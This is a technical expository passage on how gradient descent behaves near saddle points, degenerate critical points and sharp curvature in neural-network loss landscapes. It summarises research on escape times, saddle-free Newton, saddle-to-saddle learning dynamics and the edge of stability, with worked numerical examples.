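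These assumptions exclude many networks. ReLU networks fail them because their losses have kinks. Even the two-weight network fails, because its sharpness a² + b² has no upper bound, so no global bound K exists. Lee and colleagues also need the saddles to be countable to rule them all out at once, but rescaling the weights of a ReLU neuron turns one saddle into a continuous family. According to *Block Coordinate Descent Only Converge to Minimizers* (2017), Panageas and Piliouras removed the restriction to isolated saddles. They also replaced the global bound K with a bound on a convex region that gradient descent never leaves. *Convergence of gradient descent for learning linear neural networks* (2021) extends the result to step sizes that change during training and applies it to deep linear networks.

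Avoiding the saddles does not guarantee that gradient descent reaches a minimum, because the weights may diverge to infinity. The theorem also gives no bound on the number of steps.

### A chain of saddles

Du, Lee and colleagues (2017) show in *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points* that the number of steps can be enormous. They construct a smooth function of n variables on which gradient descent passes n saddles before it reaches a minimum. Near each saddle, the function curves downward along one variable and upward along all the others.

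Two variables are enough to see the mechanism. Near the first saddle the function is

Ax₂² − γx₁²

with A larger than γ. Each step multiplies x₁ by 1 + 2ηγ and x₂ by 1 − 2ηA. Once x₁ has grown enough, the weights enter the neighbourhood of the next saddle, where the only way down is along x₂. But x₂ has been shrinking throughout the first escape, so the second one starts from a far smaller displacement. The total time to pass the second saddle is at least (A + γ)/γ times the time to pass the first, and the same factor applies again at every later saddle.

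With γ = 1 and A = e, the values in their proof, and the step size 1/(4A) from their experiments, x₁ grows by 18% per step while x₂ halves. If every variable starts at 0.1 and each neighbourhood ends at a distance of 1, the first four saddles take 14, 72, 367 and 1,874 steps. Ten saddles take about 41 million steps in total. In single-precision arithmetic, the fourth variable would round to zero before it could start growing, and gradient descent would never leave the fourth saddle.

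To turn this sketch into a proof, Du and colleagues join the pieces with polynomials, reflect the function in each coordinate to produce 2ⁿ equally good minima, and extend it to the whole space. If the starting point is drawn uniformly from a cube, gradient descent with probability one stays away from every minimum for a number of steps exponential in n. The result also covers normally distributed starting points. In simulations with 5 and 10 variables, each saddle delayed gradient descent longer than the previous one, by a constant factor. Zuo (2020) argues in *A Realistic Example in 2 Dimension that Gradient Descent Takes Exponential Time* that two variables are enough for an exponential delay.

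Du and colleagues' construction works because the direction that leads out of a later saddle curves steeply upward at all the earlier ones. In linear networks with spare hidden units, by contrast, the escapes run in parallel. Near the origin, the displacement towards a pattern of strength σ grows at rate σ, and it keeps growing at that rate along the idle units after the network has fitted stronger patterns. The total time therefore doesn't depend on the number of saddles on the route, and is about ln(1/ε)/(ησ), where σ is the strength of the weakest pattern. Du and colleagues acknowledge that gradient descent may stay fast on functions with special structure. Nobody has shown that the loss of a practical network contains a long chain of saddles like those in the construction.

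### Adding noise on purpose

Random noise keeps the displacement from shrinking to zero. In *Escaping From Saddle Points*, Ge, Huang and colleagues (2015) add a random vector of length 1 to the gradient at every step. They prove that this method gets close to a local minimum in a number of steps polynomial in the number of weights, M. The proof requires every point to have a sizeable gradient, a Hessian eigenvalue below some −γ, or a nearby minimum around which the loss curves upward in every direction. The two-weight network fails this condition too, because its valley floor is flat.

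A polynomial bound on the number of steps can still be too large to be useful. In *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently*, Jin, Ge and colleagues (2017) put the number of steps in that result at M⁴ or more for M weights, which is 10²⁴ for a million weights. Their own method runs ordinary gradient descent and adds a small random push when the gradient is small and no push has occurred recently.

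They aim for a point where the gradient is no longer than g and no Hessian eigenvalue is below −√(ρg), where ρ limits how fast the Hessian changes from place to place. With K as before, and up to a constant, the method needs at most

K (L₀ − L*) / g² × log⁴( M K (L₀ − L*) / (g² δ) )

steps. L₀ is the starting loss, L* the lowest possible loss and δ the accepted chance of failure. Plain gradient descent needs K(L₀ − L*)/g² steps merely to find a small gradient, and the result may be a saddle. Avoiding strict saddles therefore adds only the logarithmic factor.

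The escape time depends only weakly on the number of weights, M. A random push of length r has a component of about r/√M along any one direction, which by the escape formula adds about ½ ln M/(ημ) steps. At ημ = 0.1, that is about 72 extra steps for a million weights and 145 for a trillion.

The hard part of the proof is that the Hessian changes as the weights move. Jin and colleagues compare two starting points that differ only along the escape direction, by at least δr/(2√M), and show that at least one of them escapes. The starting points that remain stuck therefore form a thin, possibly warped sheet that fills very little of the ball from which the push is drawn. They suspect, but do not prove, that at least one factor of log M is unavoidable.

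The rate depends much more heavily on μ. For an eigenvalue of −0.005 to count as a saddle when ρ = 1, g must be below 0.000025, so 1/g² exceeds 1.6 billion. This is a worst-case bound, and escape is typically far quicker, but the bound does not rule out slow escape from plateaus with weak negative curvature.

*On Nonconvex Optimization for Machine Learning* (Jin, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2019) extends the result to mini-batches by adding extra noise at every step of stochastic gradient descent. The method needs about 1/g⁴ steps, with logarithmic dependence on M, if the gradient on each example changes smoothly with the weights. Without that smoothness, the bound is M times larger. *Escape saddle points by a simple gradient-descent based algorithm* (2021) reduces the power of the logarithm.

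### When mini-batch noise is enough

In practice, hardly anyone adds such noise. Daneshmand, Kohler and colleagues (2018), in *Escaping Saddles with Stochastic Gradients*, ask whether the randomness of mini-batches can do the same job. It need not push the weights in every direction. If all the inputs lie in a subspace, for instance, a single-layer model receives no noise perpendicular to it. Their condition, *correlated negative curvature*, concerns only the direction that matters:

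average of (v · gradient on one example)² > γ

where v is the eigenvector of the most negative eigenvalue and the positive constant γ is the same at every setting of the weights.

Under this condition, the number of steps does not depend on M. Gradient descent with an occasional stochastic step takes about 1/g² steps, up to logarithmic factors. For plain stochastic gradient descent with a periodic larger step, the bound is about 1/g¹⁰, which is too loose to explain any practical training time.

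Daneshmand and colleagues prove that, for single-layer models with certain smooth losses, the noise has a component along every negative eigenvector. The mean square of this component is at least proportional to λ², where λ is the eigenvalue, so directions with more negative curvature are guaranteed more noise. The same paper also measures the noise in networks trained on MNIST digits, at 30 random weight settings for each network size. As the networks became wider or deeper, the component along the most negative eigenvector stayed substantial, while that of evenly spread random noise fell as 1/M. These measurements support the condition at typical weights but do not test it at saddles, where it has to hold.

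Mini-batch noise cannot move the weights off the most familiar saddle, the origin of the two-weight network. The gradient on an example with target y is (ab − y)(b, a), which is zero at the origin for every y, so the noise is zero there too. The noise also vanishes for the idle units at the saddles of linear networks.

Close to such a saddle, the noise multiplies the displacement instead of adding to it. If the target is 0 or 2 with equal probability and η is 0.1, the displacement along a = b grows by a factor of 1 or 1.2 at each step. The typical growth factor is √1.2 ≈ 1.095, slightly less than the 1.1 without noise. Escape from these saddles therefore depends on the size of the starting weights, whereas the theorems rely on noise.

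### Saddle-free Newton

Escape by gradient descent is slow when μ is small because the steps are proportional to μ. Newton's method divides each component of the gradient by its eigenvalue, which removes that dependence but attracts it to saddles. Dauphin and colleagues divide by the eigenvalue's absolute value instead:

p = −|H|⁻¹ ∇L(w)

where |H| has the same eigenvectors as H and the absolute values of its eigenvalues. They call this *saddle-free Newton*. Near a saddle, a full step removes the displacement along each positive eigenvector and doubles it along each negative one, whatever μ is. Growing from 0.001 to 1 takes 10 steps for an eigenvalue of −1 and also for one of −0.005, where gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 took 72 and 13,800.

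From (0.1, 0.1) in the two-weight network, Newton's method moves toward the saddle. Saddle-free Newton instead moves to (0.20, 0.20) and then (0.42, 0.42), overshoots the valley floor to (1.17, 1.17), and moves back to (1.03, 1.03).

Other researchers had suggested the absolute value before, without much justification. Dauphin and colleagues derive it by minimising a linear approximation of the loss while limiting how far it can differ from the quadratic approximation. The difference is ½|pᵀHp|, which is awkward to handle, so they limit the larger quantity ½pᵀ|H|p instead. The solution has the same direction as the step above, though its length may differ.

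In experiments on small networks, saddle-free Newton matched stochastic gradient descent and damped Newton on the smallest network and clearly beat both on larger ones. On a deep autoencoder with seven hidden layers, stochastic gradient descent stalled at a squared error of 1.0. Switching to saddle-free Newton reduced the error to 0.57. The previous best was 0.69, from another second-order method. The same switch improved a small recurrent network for predicting characters that had also stalled, and its Hessian ended with fewer negative eigenvalues.

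These gains do not prove that saddles caused the stalls, because dividing by |λ| also speeds up progress along directions of small positive curvature, as ordinary Newton does. The best evidence that saddles were the cause comes from the recurrent network, where a damped Newton method started from the same stalled weights achieved little.

One reason the method did not become standard is the computation and memory it needs. For the autoencoder, Dauphin and colleagues restricted each update to a subspace of 500 Lanczos vectors. Building that subspace takes 500 Hessian-vector products, which require at least as much computation as a thousand gradients. For a language model with 150 million weights, storing the vectors alone would take 300 gigabytes. Lanczos iteration also finds large positive eigenvalues more easily than negative ones. Alain and colleagues found that computing 20 of the largest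 eigenvalues took much less work than computing three of the most negative.

Damping removes much of the advantage of scaling steps by 1/|λ|. Some eigenvalues are close to zero, so the method adds a constant to every |λ| to keep the steps from becoming too large. With a constant of 0.1, an eigenvalue of −0.005 yields growth of only 4.8% per step, and an escape that would take ten steps without damping takes about 150. Alain and colleagues' step-size measurements are also evidence against the 1/|λ| rule. Other methods find negative curvature through Hessian-vector products and have better guaranteed rates than gradient descent. According to Jin and colleagues, practitioners had not adopted them as of 2019 because they need nested loops and extra settings.

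### Optimisers since 2025

Recent work on negative curvature has mostly been small in scale. *Nonlinear discretizations and Newton's method* (2025) compares saddle-free Newton with BFGS, which builds an approximate Hessian from successive gradients and ignores negative curvature. In 15 runs on a toy regression problem, both methods reached one of the two minima every time. On this problem, it was enough to keep the optimiser from being drawn to saddles, and stepping along directions of negative curvature did not improve the result.

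Mudrik, Kaminer and colleagues (2026), in *Saddle Point Evasion via Curvature-Regularized Gradient Dynamics*, add a smooth penalty on negative Hessian eigenvalues to the objective. The penalised objective falls steadily, at a rate the user can choose. In their numerical experiments, the method reached points with zero gradient and no negative eigenvalues in cases where gradient descent failed. Computing the penalty's gradient involves third derivatives and the eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues, so it would take a lot of computation for a large network.

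An approach that takes less computation is to make the step length independent of the gradient's length. *Dimension-Free Saddle-Point Escape in Muon* (2026) concerns Muon, an optimiser that replaces the gradient of each weight matrix with a matrix whose singular values are all about 1. In the two-weight network each matrix is a single number, so this update moves each weight by exactly η in the direction opposite to the sign of its gradient. If the weights start 0.001 from the saddle along a = b and η = 0.1, their distance from the saddle passes 1 in eight steps, and a smaller μ would not slow the escape. Adam's rescaling has a similar effect.

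The fixed step length also causes a problem when the two weights have opposite signs. From (0.01, −0.005), the same update jumps to (−0.09, 0.095), then back, and repeats this forever. A decaying step size breaks the cycle once η falls below 0.005, the sum of the two weights. Both weights can then become positive, and from there every step moves away from the saddle.

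## Zero eigenvalues, flat valleys and degenerate saddles

Every escape time so far has depended on a negative eigenvalue. Some saddles have no negative eigenvalues, because the loss falls only along directions in which the Hessian's eigenvalue is zero. The Hessian alone cannot distinguish such a saddle from a minimum, as we saw with x² + y⁴ and x² − y⁴ in the first section. The table adds a flat valley, x², and compares gradient flow on all three functions.

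| Loss | The origin is | Gradient flow from x = 0, y = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| x² | one point on a valley floor, the y-axis | does not move |
| x² + y⁴ | an isolated minimum | y halves after a time of 375,000 |
| x² − y⁴ | a saddle | y reaches 1 after a time of 125,000 |

The index cannot classify a critical point when the Hessian has no negative eigenvalues and at least one zero eigenvalue. A negative eigenvalue would rule out a local minimum, because the function decreases along its eigenvector whatever the other eigenvalues are. All three functions have the same Hessian at the origin, so each has index 0 there.

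Higher derivatives along the zero direction don't always distinguish a minimum from a saddle. The function (x − y²)(x − 2y²) has the same Hessian at the origin, and along the y-axis it equals 2y⁴, which looks like a minimum. But on the curve x = 1.5y² it equals −¼y⁴, so the origin is a saddle, even though the function rises at first along every straight line out of it.

Numerical cutoffs can also hide negative curvature near a degenerate saddle. At a distance y along the y-axis from the saddle of x² − y⁴, the smaller Hessian eigenvalue is −12y². With the cutoff of −0.00001 that Frye and colleagues used, every point on the axis within 0.0009 of this saddle has a measured index of 0.

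### Where exact zeros come from

Exact zero eigenvalues often come from connected sets of critical points. If the gradient is zero all along a curve, its derivative along the curve is also zero, so the Hessian maps the curve's tangent vectors to zero.

Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights by a positive constant and dividing its outgoing weights by the same constant traces a curve of constant loss, so each active hidden unit contributes one zero eigenvalue at a critical point. In a linear network, one can multiply the weights into the hidden layer by any invertible matrix and the weights out of it by the inverse, which gives r² independent flat directions when all r hidden units are in use. The linear network with two hidden units and target strengths 4, 3, 2 and 1 has 16 weights, and four of its Hessian eigenvalues are zero at each critical point that uses both units.

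Chitour and colleagues prove that, at every critical point of the loss of a linear network with one hidden layer, the directions with zero eigenvalue are exactly those that lead to other critical points. The result requires that the layer be at least as wide as the output and that the target's singular values all be different. Under these conditions, the loss has no saddles like that of x² − y⁴.

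Rescaling guarantees a zero eigenvalue only where the gradient is zero. Elsewhere the curve of constant loss can bend away from its tangent, which is why the two-weight network has an eigenvalue of −0.10 at (1.05, 1.05).

Cross-entropy adds straight flat directions, because the loss doesn't change when every class's score rises by the same amount. Raising all the output biases equally has this effect, as does adding the same vector to the output weights of every class. A last hidden layer of 70 units therefore gives 71 zero eigenvalues, 70 from the weights and one from the biases. These eigenvalues are zero at every setting of the weights, because the loss is constant along the whole line.

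Rescalings and score shifts explain six of the eight zero eigenvalues of the smallest two-cluster classifier without biases. Its four hidden units give four rescalings, and the two units in its last hidden layer give two score shifts. The other two zeros belong to weights that only lower the input of an inactive unit further below zero. Larger networks have far fewer of these symmetries than weights. With ReLU units, the 60,630-weight digit classifier from the discussion of skewed spectra has only 140 rescalings and 71 shifts.

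Splitting a hidden unit in two at a critical point, as in the student network, creates a line of critical points. The copy takes the original's incoming weights, and the original outgoing weight v is divided into γv for the copy and (1 − γ)v for the original. The gradient for the copy's outgoing weight equals the original's, and the gradient for its incoming weights is γ times the old one, so both remain zero for every γ.

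In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026) use "unit" broadly, to mean a neuron, a convolutional kernel or an attention head. They credit the copying construction to Fukumizu and Amari (2000) and extend it to copies whose weights are proportional rather than equal, which ReLU units allow. Every critical point of a narrow network, even a global minimum with loss far above zero, therefore reappears as a critical point in every wider one.

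The index can change along such a line although the loss does not. Suppose the network has one hidden layer of smooth units and one output, and the narrow network was at a minimum with only positive eigenvalues. If the incoming weights of the two copies move apart by δ, in proportions that cancel the first-order change in the output, the loss changes by ½γ(1 − γ)B, where B depends on δ, the errors and the activation's second derivative but not on γ. If B is positive for every nonzero δ, the points with γ between 0 and 1 are local minima, and those with γ below 0 or above 1 are saddles.

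Having more weights than constraints, which limited the rank of the Gauss–Newton term earlier, produces far more zeros than any of these. These zeros correspond to directions along a valley floor. A network that fits N examples exactly, with k outputs each, satisfies Nk equations. If the equations are independent, the solutions form a surface whose dimension is the number of weights minus Nk. The valley floor of the two-weight network is the smallest case, with one equation.

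Sumio Watanabe developed *singular learning theory* for models whose Hessian has zero eigenvalues at the best fit. The theory uses volume instead of curvature to describe a minimum. Near a minimum, the volume of weights whose loss is within h of the lowest value shrinks roughly as a power of h, and the exponent is the *learning coefficient*. It is 1 for x² + y², ¾ for x² + y⁴ and ½ for the valley x². Dividing h by 10,000 therefore divides the area by 10,000, 1,000 and 100 respectively. The last two functions have the same Hessian at the origin, so the coefficient can distinguish minima that the Hessian cannot. In Bayesian statistics, it replaces half the number of weights as the measure of a model's complexity. The coefficient describes only minima, so it does not help with saddles.

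### A saddle with no curvature at all

Adding a third weight to the two-weight network makes its saddle degenerate:

L = ½(abc − 1)²

For the loss ½(abc − 1)², the second derivative with respect to a is (bc)², and the mixed derivative for a and b is c(2abc − 1). The other entries of the Hessian follow the same pattern, so the whole Hessian is zero at the origin. Near the origin, the loss is about ½ − abc, which is below ½ where abc is positive and above ½ where abc is negative. The origin is therefore a saddle with loss ½ and index 0. The perturbed gradient descent of Jin and colleagues is designed to stop at points with a small gradient and no strongly negative eigenvalue, so stopping at this saddle satisfies its guarantee.

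The other critical points near the origin are strict saddles. At (a, 0, 0), the Hessian has eigenvalues a, −a and 0. These saddles form three lines that cross at the origin.

If all three weights start at the same small value w, gradient flow follows

dw/dt = (1 − w³) w²

compared with (1 − w²)w in the two-weight network. Starting from 0.001, the weights of the two-weight network double every 0.69 time units and approach the valley after about 7. In the three-weight network the growth rate is itself proportional to w. The first doubling takes 500 time units, the next 250, and the weights approach the valley after about 1,000. At time 990 each weight has reached only 0.1, and the loss has fallen by 0.2%. At a step size of 0.1, this is the difference between about 70 steps and about 10,000.

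The signs of the starting weights also affect the escape time. Escape takes about 510 time units from (0.001, 0.002, 0.003) but about 890 from (−0.001, 0.002, 0.003), because the negative weight must cross zero before the product can grow. If the three weights are equal in absolute value and their product is negative, they shrink to the origin, but a random start has zero probability of meeting this condition.

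The theorem of Lee and colleagues does not cover this saddle because the saddle is not strict. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021) prove that gradient flow from very small random weights leaves the origin with probability 1 if the deep linear network has at most three layers of weights. For more layers, they prove only that the probability is at least ½, and they conjecture that it is 1.

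### Escape times in deep networks

Jacot and colleagues also derive how long the escape takes when every layer starts at a small scale ε. The time grows as log(1/ε) for two layers of weights and as ε^(−(L−2)) for L layers when L is greater than 2. The logarithmic law of Rawal and DeWeese for two small layers in a smooth nonlinear network has a counterpart for any number r of them. If only the first r layers start at scale ε, the escape time is proportional to

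- 1/Γ if r = 1
- log(1/ε)/Γ if r = 2
- ε^(−(r−2))/Γ if r is 3 or more

where Γ again measures how strongly inputs and targets correlate. The exponent depends on the number of small layers, and the total depth changes only the constant in front. A chain of single weights shows the sizes involved. Here Γ is 1, the other weights stay at 1, and the times come from the leading term of the growth equation, with escape at w = 1.

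| Small weights r | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| 3 | 9 | 99 | 999 |
| 4 | 50 | 5,000 | 500,000 |

The proof depends on the small layers growing together. In linear networks, conserved quantities such as a² − b² ensure this. Smooth activations break the conservation, and Rawal and DeWeese derive the exact error. It involves zσ′(z) − σ(z), where σ is the activation function and z is a unit's input. For tanh this is about −⅔z³, which is less than a millionth in magnitude at z = 0.01, so the layers stay almost in step until the network has left the saddle.

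The law requires a smooth activation that is zero at zero and increasing there, which admits tanh, GELU and SiLU but not ReLU. The network must have one output and train by gradient flow on squared loss. The inputs must have zero mean, vary in every direction and have no extreme tails. Γ must be positive, which rules out targets that have no linear correlation with the input, even learnable ones. If two features of the target have opposite signs and overlap, their contributions to Γ can cancel, which slows the escape.

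The starting weights must also give an output that correlates positively with the linear part of the target. Half of all random starts fail this condition, since flipping every sign in the last layer reverses the correlation. In the three-weight chain, such a start delayed the escape by a constant factor. The same may well hold in wider networks, but the theorem does not cover that case.

Rawal and DeWeese checked the law on tanh networks for r from 1 to 6. For each r, they set the constant from the smallest ε and predicted the escape times at the other scales. The predictions agreed closely with simulated gradient flow. For r = 4, they repeated the test with GELU and SiLU. The factor assumed to be constant changed by only about 10% when ε rose from 12% to 60% of the escape threshold, and by almost the same amount for all three activations. The dependence on Γ also held on MNIST and CIFAR-10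 images, with the constant set from a single MNIST run. It held too when they replaced gradient flow with ordinary or mini-batch gradient descent. These checks support the law well, but it applies only until the network first leaves the saddle.

ReLU networks need other tools, because their Hessian does not exist at the origin. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026), in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, replace eigenvectors with *escape directions*, along which the weights grow without changing direction. Near the origin of a network with L layers, multiplying all the weights by s multiplies the change in loss by s^L, and the weights grow according to the same logarithmic and power laws as in linear networks. Along the fastest escape direction, the weight matrices of deep layers are close to rank one. This guarantee is weak at realistic depths, because the largest singular value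 in layer ℓ exceeds the others by a factor of only about ℓ^(1/4), which is 2 at layer 16. Bantzis and colleagues also construct a small dataset for which the first layer's matrix has rank two, so the early layers need not be close to rank one.

### Learning one component at a time

The first escape often leads to another saddle. Training then alternates between plateaus and sudden drops in the loss, which researchers call *saddle-to-saddle* training. Saxe and others (2014) gave the classic analysis for deep linear networks. As Jacot and colleagues summarise it, the network learns the target's patterns one by one.

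The table describes a linear network with four hidden units and a target whose patterns have strengths 4, 3, 2 and 1. If the weights start small and aligned with the patterns, the fitted strength p of each pattern follows dp/dt = 2p(σ − p), where σ is the pattern's full strength. The last two columns give the time at which the next pattern is half fitted, for two starting sizes of the weights.

| Patterns fitted | Loss | Index | Start 0.001 | Start 0.000001 |
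|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 15 | 16 | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 7 | 9 | 2.5 | 4.8 |
| 4 and 3 | 2.5 | 4 | 3.6 | 7.1 |
| 4, 3 and 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 6.9 | 13.8 |
| all | 0 | 0 | | |

Each row is a critical point, and all but the last are strict saddles. A pattern takes about 2.2/σ time units to rise from 10% to 90% of its strength, wherever the weights start, but the gaps between rises grow with the logarithm of 1/ε. When ε is 0.001, the first two rises overlap and the loss hardly levels off between them, but the overlap is gone when ε is 0.000001.

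Zhang and colleagues prove a matching result for random initial weights of size ε. When the weights have grown to ordinary size along the strongest pattern, which has strength s₁, their components along the other patterns are still of order ε^(1−s₂/s₁), where s₂ is the next strength. For strengths 4 and 3, this is ε^(1/4), or about 0.18 for ε = 0.001 and 0.03 for ε = 0.000001. The flow therefore passes close to the second saddle only if the initial weights are extremely small.

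Their explanation for the route uses the duplicated units described above. If two units have equal weights, their gradients are equal, so gradient flow keeps them equal. A wide network whose units are exact copies of each other therefore behaves like a narrow one and heads for the narrow network's minimum, which is a saddle of the wide network. If the units differ slightly, the differences eventually grow and add one more effective unit.

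Some networks learn one unit at a time instead of one pattern at a time. When the output is quadratic in a unit's incoming weights, as in a simplified form of attention, the growth near zero resembles dv/dt = v². If two units start at 0.0010 and 0.0009, the smaller is still at 0.009 when the larger reaches 1. More attention heads shorten the plateaus in these models because the largest starting values lie closer together, whereas extra width makes little difference in linear networks.

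In *Alternating Gradient Flows*, Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025) describe two-layer networks in a similar way. During a plateau, dormant neurons slowly turn towards useful directions, and when the loss drops, one of them grows rapidly. Their procedure alternates between these two steps. They prove that it matches gradient flow in the limit as the starting weights go to zero for *diagonal linear networks*, in which each input has its own chain of weights. For quadratic networks that learn modular addition (clock arithmetic), it predicts that the network learns the components of different frequencies in decreasing order of size.

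The index is even less informative in deeper networks. In a linear network with three or more layers of weights, Jacot and colleagues show that the Hessian at the first saddle after the origin has no negative eigenvalue either. Its eigenvalues are positive along changes that stay within the narrow network and zero along the escape directions. A run from small weights can thus cross several plateaus, each at a lower loss, while the index is 0 at every saddle. They prove only the passage from the origin to the next saddle and conjecture the rest, partly because of this degeneracy and partly because the flow may reach a saddle along a path with no component in an escape direction.

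### When the steps appear and when they merge

The scale of the starting weights matters most. Jacot and colleagues draw the weights of a linear network of width n with variance n^(−γ). In wide networks, training starts near a global minimum and far from any saddle if γ is below 1, and near a saddle if γ is above 1. In their experiments with four layers of weights and widths of 10, 100 and 1,000, the plateaus disappeared with growing width for γ below 1, lengthened for γ above 1, and stayed about the same length at γ = 1.

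Small initial weights are not strictly necessary for plateaus. Zhang and colleagues started linear networks from large, low-rank weights, far from any saddle. The loss first fell exponentially and then went through plateaus, because the network still behaved like a narrow one. A tanh network with small initial weights develops rank-one weights early in training, but nothing keeps them rank-one once its units leave the range where tanh is nearly linear, and training need not visit further saddles.

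Steps can also merge because of the task. If all the patterns of a linear network have the same strength, it learns them together after a single plateau. A network with one output has only one linear pattern to follow out of the origin. Rawal and DeWeese find that, as a result, it leaves the first saddle once even when the target has several nonlinear features, and that these features all grow in fixed proportions. *Precise Dynamics of Diagonal Linear Networks* (2025) reports that the components make their transitions at separate times when the starting weights are small, and at one shared time when they are large.

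*Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (Martin, Bach and Biroli, 2026) considers a network with many patterns to learn, where the numbers of inputs, hidden units and outputs grow in proportion. If the starting scale is ρ, then by time s·log(1/ρ) the network has learned all the patterns stronger than 1/(2s), as far as its width allows. This threshold falls continuously as s grows. When the pattern strengths form a continuum, the loss therefore falls smoothly instead of in steps, although the learned strength of each pattern still stays flat before it rises.

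The initial plateau remains in this limit. Martin and colleagues show that during this plateau, the network's singular directions line up with those of the target within a time that does not depend on ρ, while the loss stays at its starting value. Simulations with 500 inputs matched both phases. A network near a saddle can therefore find most of the right directions while its loss curve is flat.

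There is less evidence from practical networks. Rawal and DeWeese cite staircase loss curves in image models, including residual networks and vision transformers, from experiments that varied the initialization scale or a related setting. For deep nonlinear networks, proofs cover at most the first escape from a saddle. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) lists saddle-to-saddle behaviour over a whole training run as an open problem, especially for deeper networks.

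## Large positive eigenvalues and the step size

Every escape time so far has depended on the step size η, and the largest positive eigenvalue limits η. In a skewed spectrum, a few outliers can therefore slow progress in all the other directions, even with no saddle nearby.

### One step size for every direction

Take a loss with one steep and one flat direction:

L = ½(100x² + 0.01y²)

The Hessian of f(x, y) = ½(100x² + 0.01y²) has eigenvalues 100 and 0.01, so each step of gradient descent with step size η multiplies x by 1 − 100η and y by 1 − 0.01η. If η exceeds 2/100 = 0.02, the magnitude of x grows without limit from any nonzero starting value.

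| Step size | Factor for x | Factor for y | Steps for y to shrink by a factor of e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.99999 | 100,000 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.9999 | 10,000 |
| 0.019 | −0.9 | 0.99981 | about 5,300 |
| 0.021 | −1.1 | 0.99979 | x diverges first |

The ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue, here 10,000, is the *condition number*. With any fixed step size, shrinking both components by a factor of e takes at least about 5,000 steps, half the condition number.

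The flat direction matters only if the weights have far to go along it. Suppose training starts at x = 1, y = 100, where each direction contributes 50 to the loss. One step of size 0.01 removes the contribution of x, but the contribution of y then takes 5,000 steps to shrink by a factor of e. A plot of this loss shows a sharp drop followed by an apparent plateau, although the function has no saddle. For the classifiers in *Hessian Surgery*, the component along a direction with a typical bulk eigenvalue would take about 62,000 steps to shrink by a factor of e at a step size of one over the sharpness.

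### What preconditioning changes

*Preconditioning* multiplies the gradient by the inverse of a positive matrix P before each step:

w_new = w − η P⁻¹∇L(w)

When gradient descent uses a preconditioner P, the eigenvalues of the *preconditioned Hessian*, P^(−½) H P^(−½), determine which step sizes are stable and how fast the error shrinks in each direction. For a quadratic loss whose Hessian H is diagonal with entries 100 and 0.01, choosing P = H makes both eigenvalues 1, and a single step of size 1 reaches the minimum.

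Finding such a P is the hard part. Adam's P is diagonal, so it can only rescale individual weights. If the loss above is rotated by 45 degrees, its steep direction lies midway between two weight axes. Both diagonal entries of the Hessian are then 50.005, and no rescaling of the weights can reduce the condition number.

Preconditioning and momentum also change the stability limit. Ordinary momentum with the usual coefficient of 0.9 raises the largest stable sharpness from 2/η to 3.8/η. Adam averages past gradients instead of adding them up, which makes its steps a tenth as long for the same η. Its stability limit for the preconditioned Hessian is therefore 38/η.

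### The edge of stability

The classical way to choose a step size η is to bound the sharpness from above and keep η below 2 divided by that bound, which guarantees that the loss falls at every step. This guarantee relies on the sharpness being a fixed feature of the problem, but Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, found that the sharpness depends on the step size.

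"Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability" (Cohen et al., 2021) trains networks by gradient descent on the full training set to avoid batch noise. One network had two hidden layers of 200 tanh units and learned 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. At a very small step size, 2/600, the sharpness rose for nearly the whole run but never reached 600. The paper calls this rise *progressive sharpening*.

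At a step size of 0.01, the sharpness reached the limit of 200 partway through training. The weights then began to jump back and forth along the top eigenvector, a little further each time, as the quadratic approximation predicts. After about 215 steps the jumps were large enough to make the loss spike. The approximation predicts that the weights then diverge, but they did not. The sharpness stayed at or just above 200 for the rest of training, while the loss fluctuated from step to step but fell over longer periods. Cohen and colleagues call this regime the *edge of stability*.

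In another run they cut the step size from 2/200 to 2/300 after 6,000 steps. The sharpness immediately started rising again and stopped near the new limit of 300. Training had evidently been tending towards sharper regions, and the larger step size had kept the sharpness from rising further.

Small step sizes avoid the edge of stability but need more steps. With cross-entropy loss, the small network needed 3,700 steps at a step size where the sharpness never reached the limit, and 1,000 at a larger one where it did. For a VGG network, a standard image classifier, the sharpness under gradient flow rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6. To follow this path, plain gradient descent would need a step size below 0.0009 at the peak.

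Sharpening is weaker in wider or shallower networks and on easier tasks. With cross-entropy, the sharpness usually falls at the end of training, because confident predictions contribute little curvature. Nobody has a general explanation for why the sharpness rises.

### How the oscillation lowers the sharpness

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022) explain in *Self-Stabilization* why the weights do not diverge. Their explanation depends on the third-order term of the loss, which the quadratic approximation leaves out.

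Let u be the top eigenvector, S the sharpness and x the displacement of the weights along u from a reference point w. The gradient at the displaced point is approximately

∇L(w + xu) ≈ ∇L(w) + xSu + ½x²∇S(w)

The second term makes the weights jump back and forth. The third term is the gradient of ½Sx², the extra loss from being partway up the valley wall. Gradient descent can reduce this extra loss by moving to where the wall is less steep, so each step also lowers the sharpness a little. The sign of x does not matter because the term depends on x².

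Now let z be the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η. Write α for the rate at which ordinary descent raises the sharpness and β for the squared length of ∇S. Then

x_new ≈ −(1 + ηz) x

z_new ≈ z + η(α − ½βx²)

These two equations produce a cycle with four stages.

1. While x is tiny, the sharpness rises by ηα per step.
2. Once z is positive, x changes sign at every step and grows. With η = 0.01 and a sharpness of 205, it grows by 5% per step, or tenfold in 47 steps.
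3. When x exceeds √(2α/β), the third-order term outweighs progressive sharpening, and the sharpness starts to fall.
4. The sharpness drops below 2/η, the oscillation shrinks, and the cycle starts again.

Damian and colleagues show that a smooth version of these equations is a form of the Lotka–Volterra predator-prey model, with the sharpness as the prey and the oscillation as the predators. The model has a conserved quantity, which keeps both bounded.

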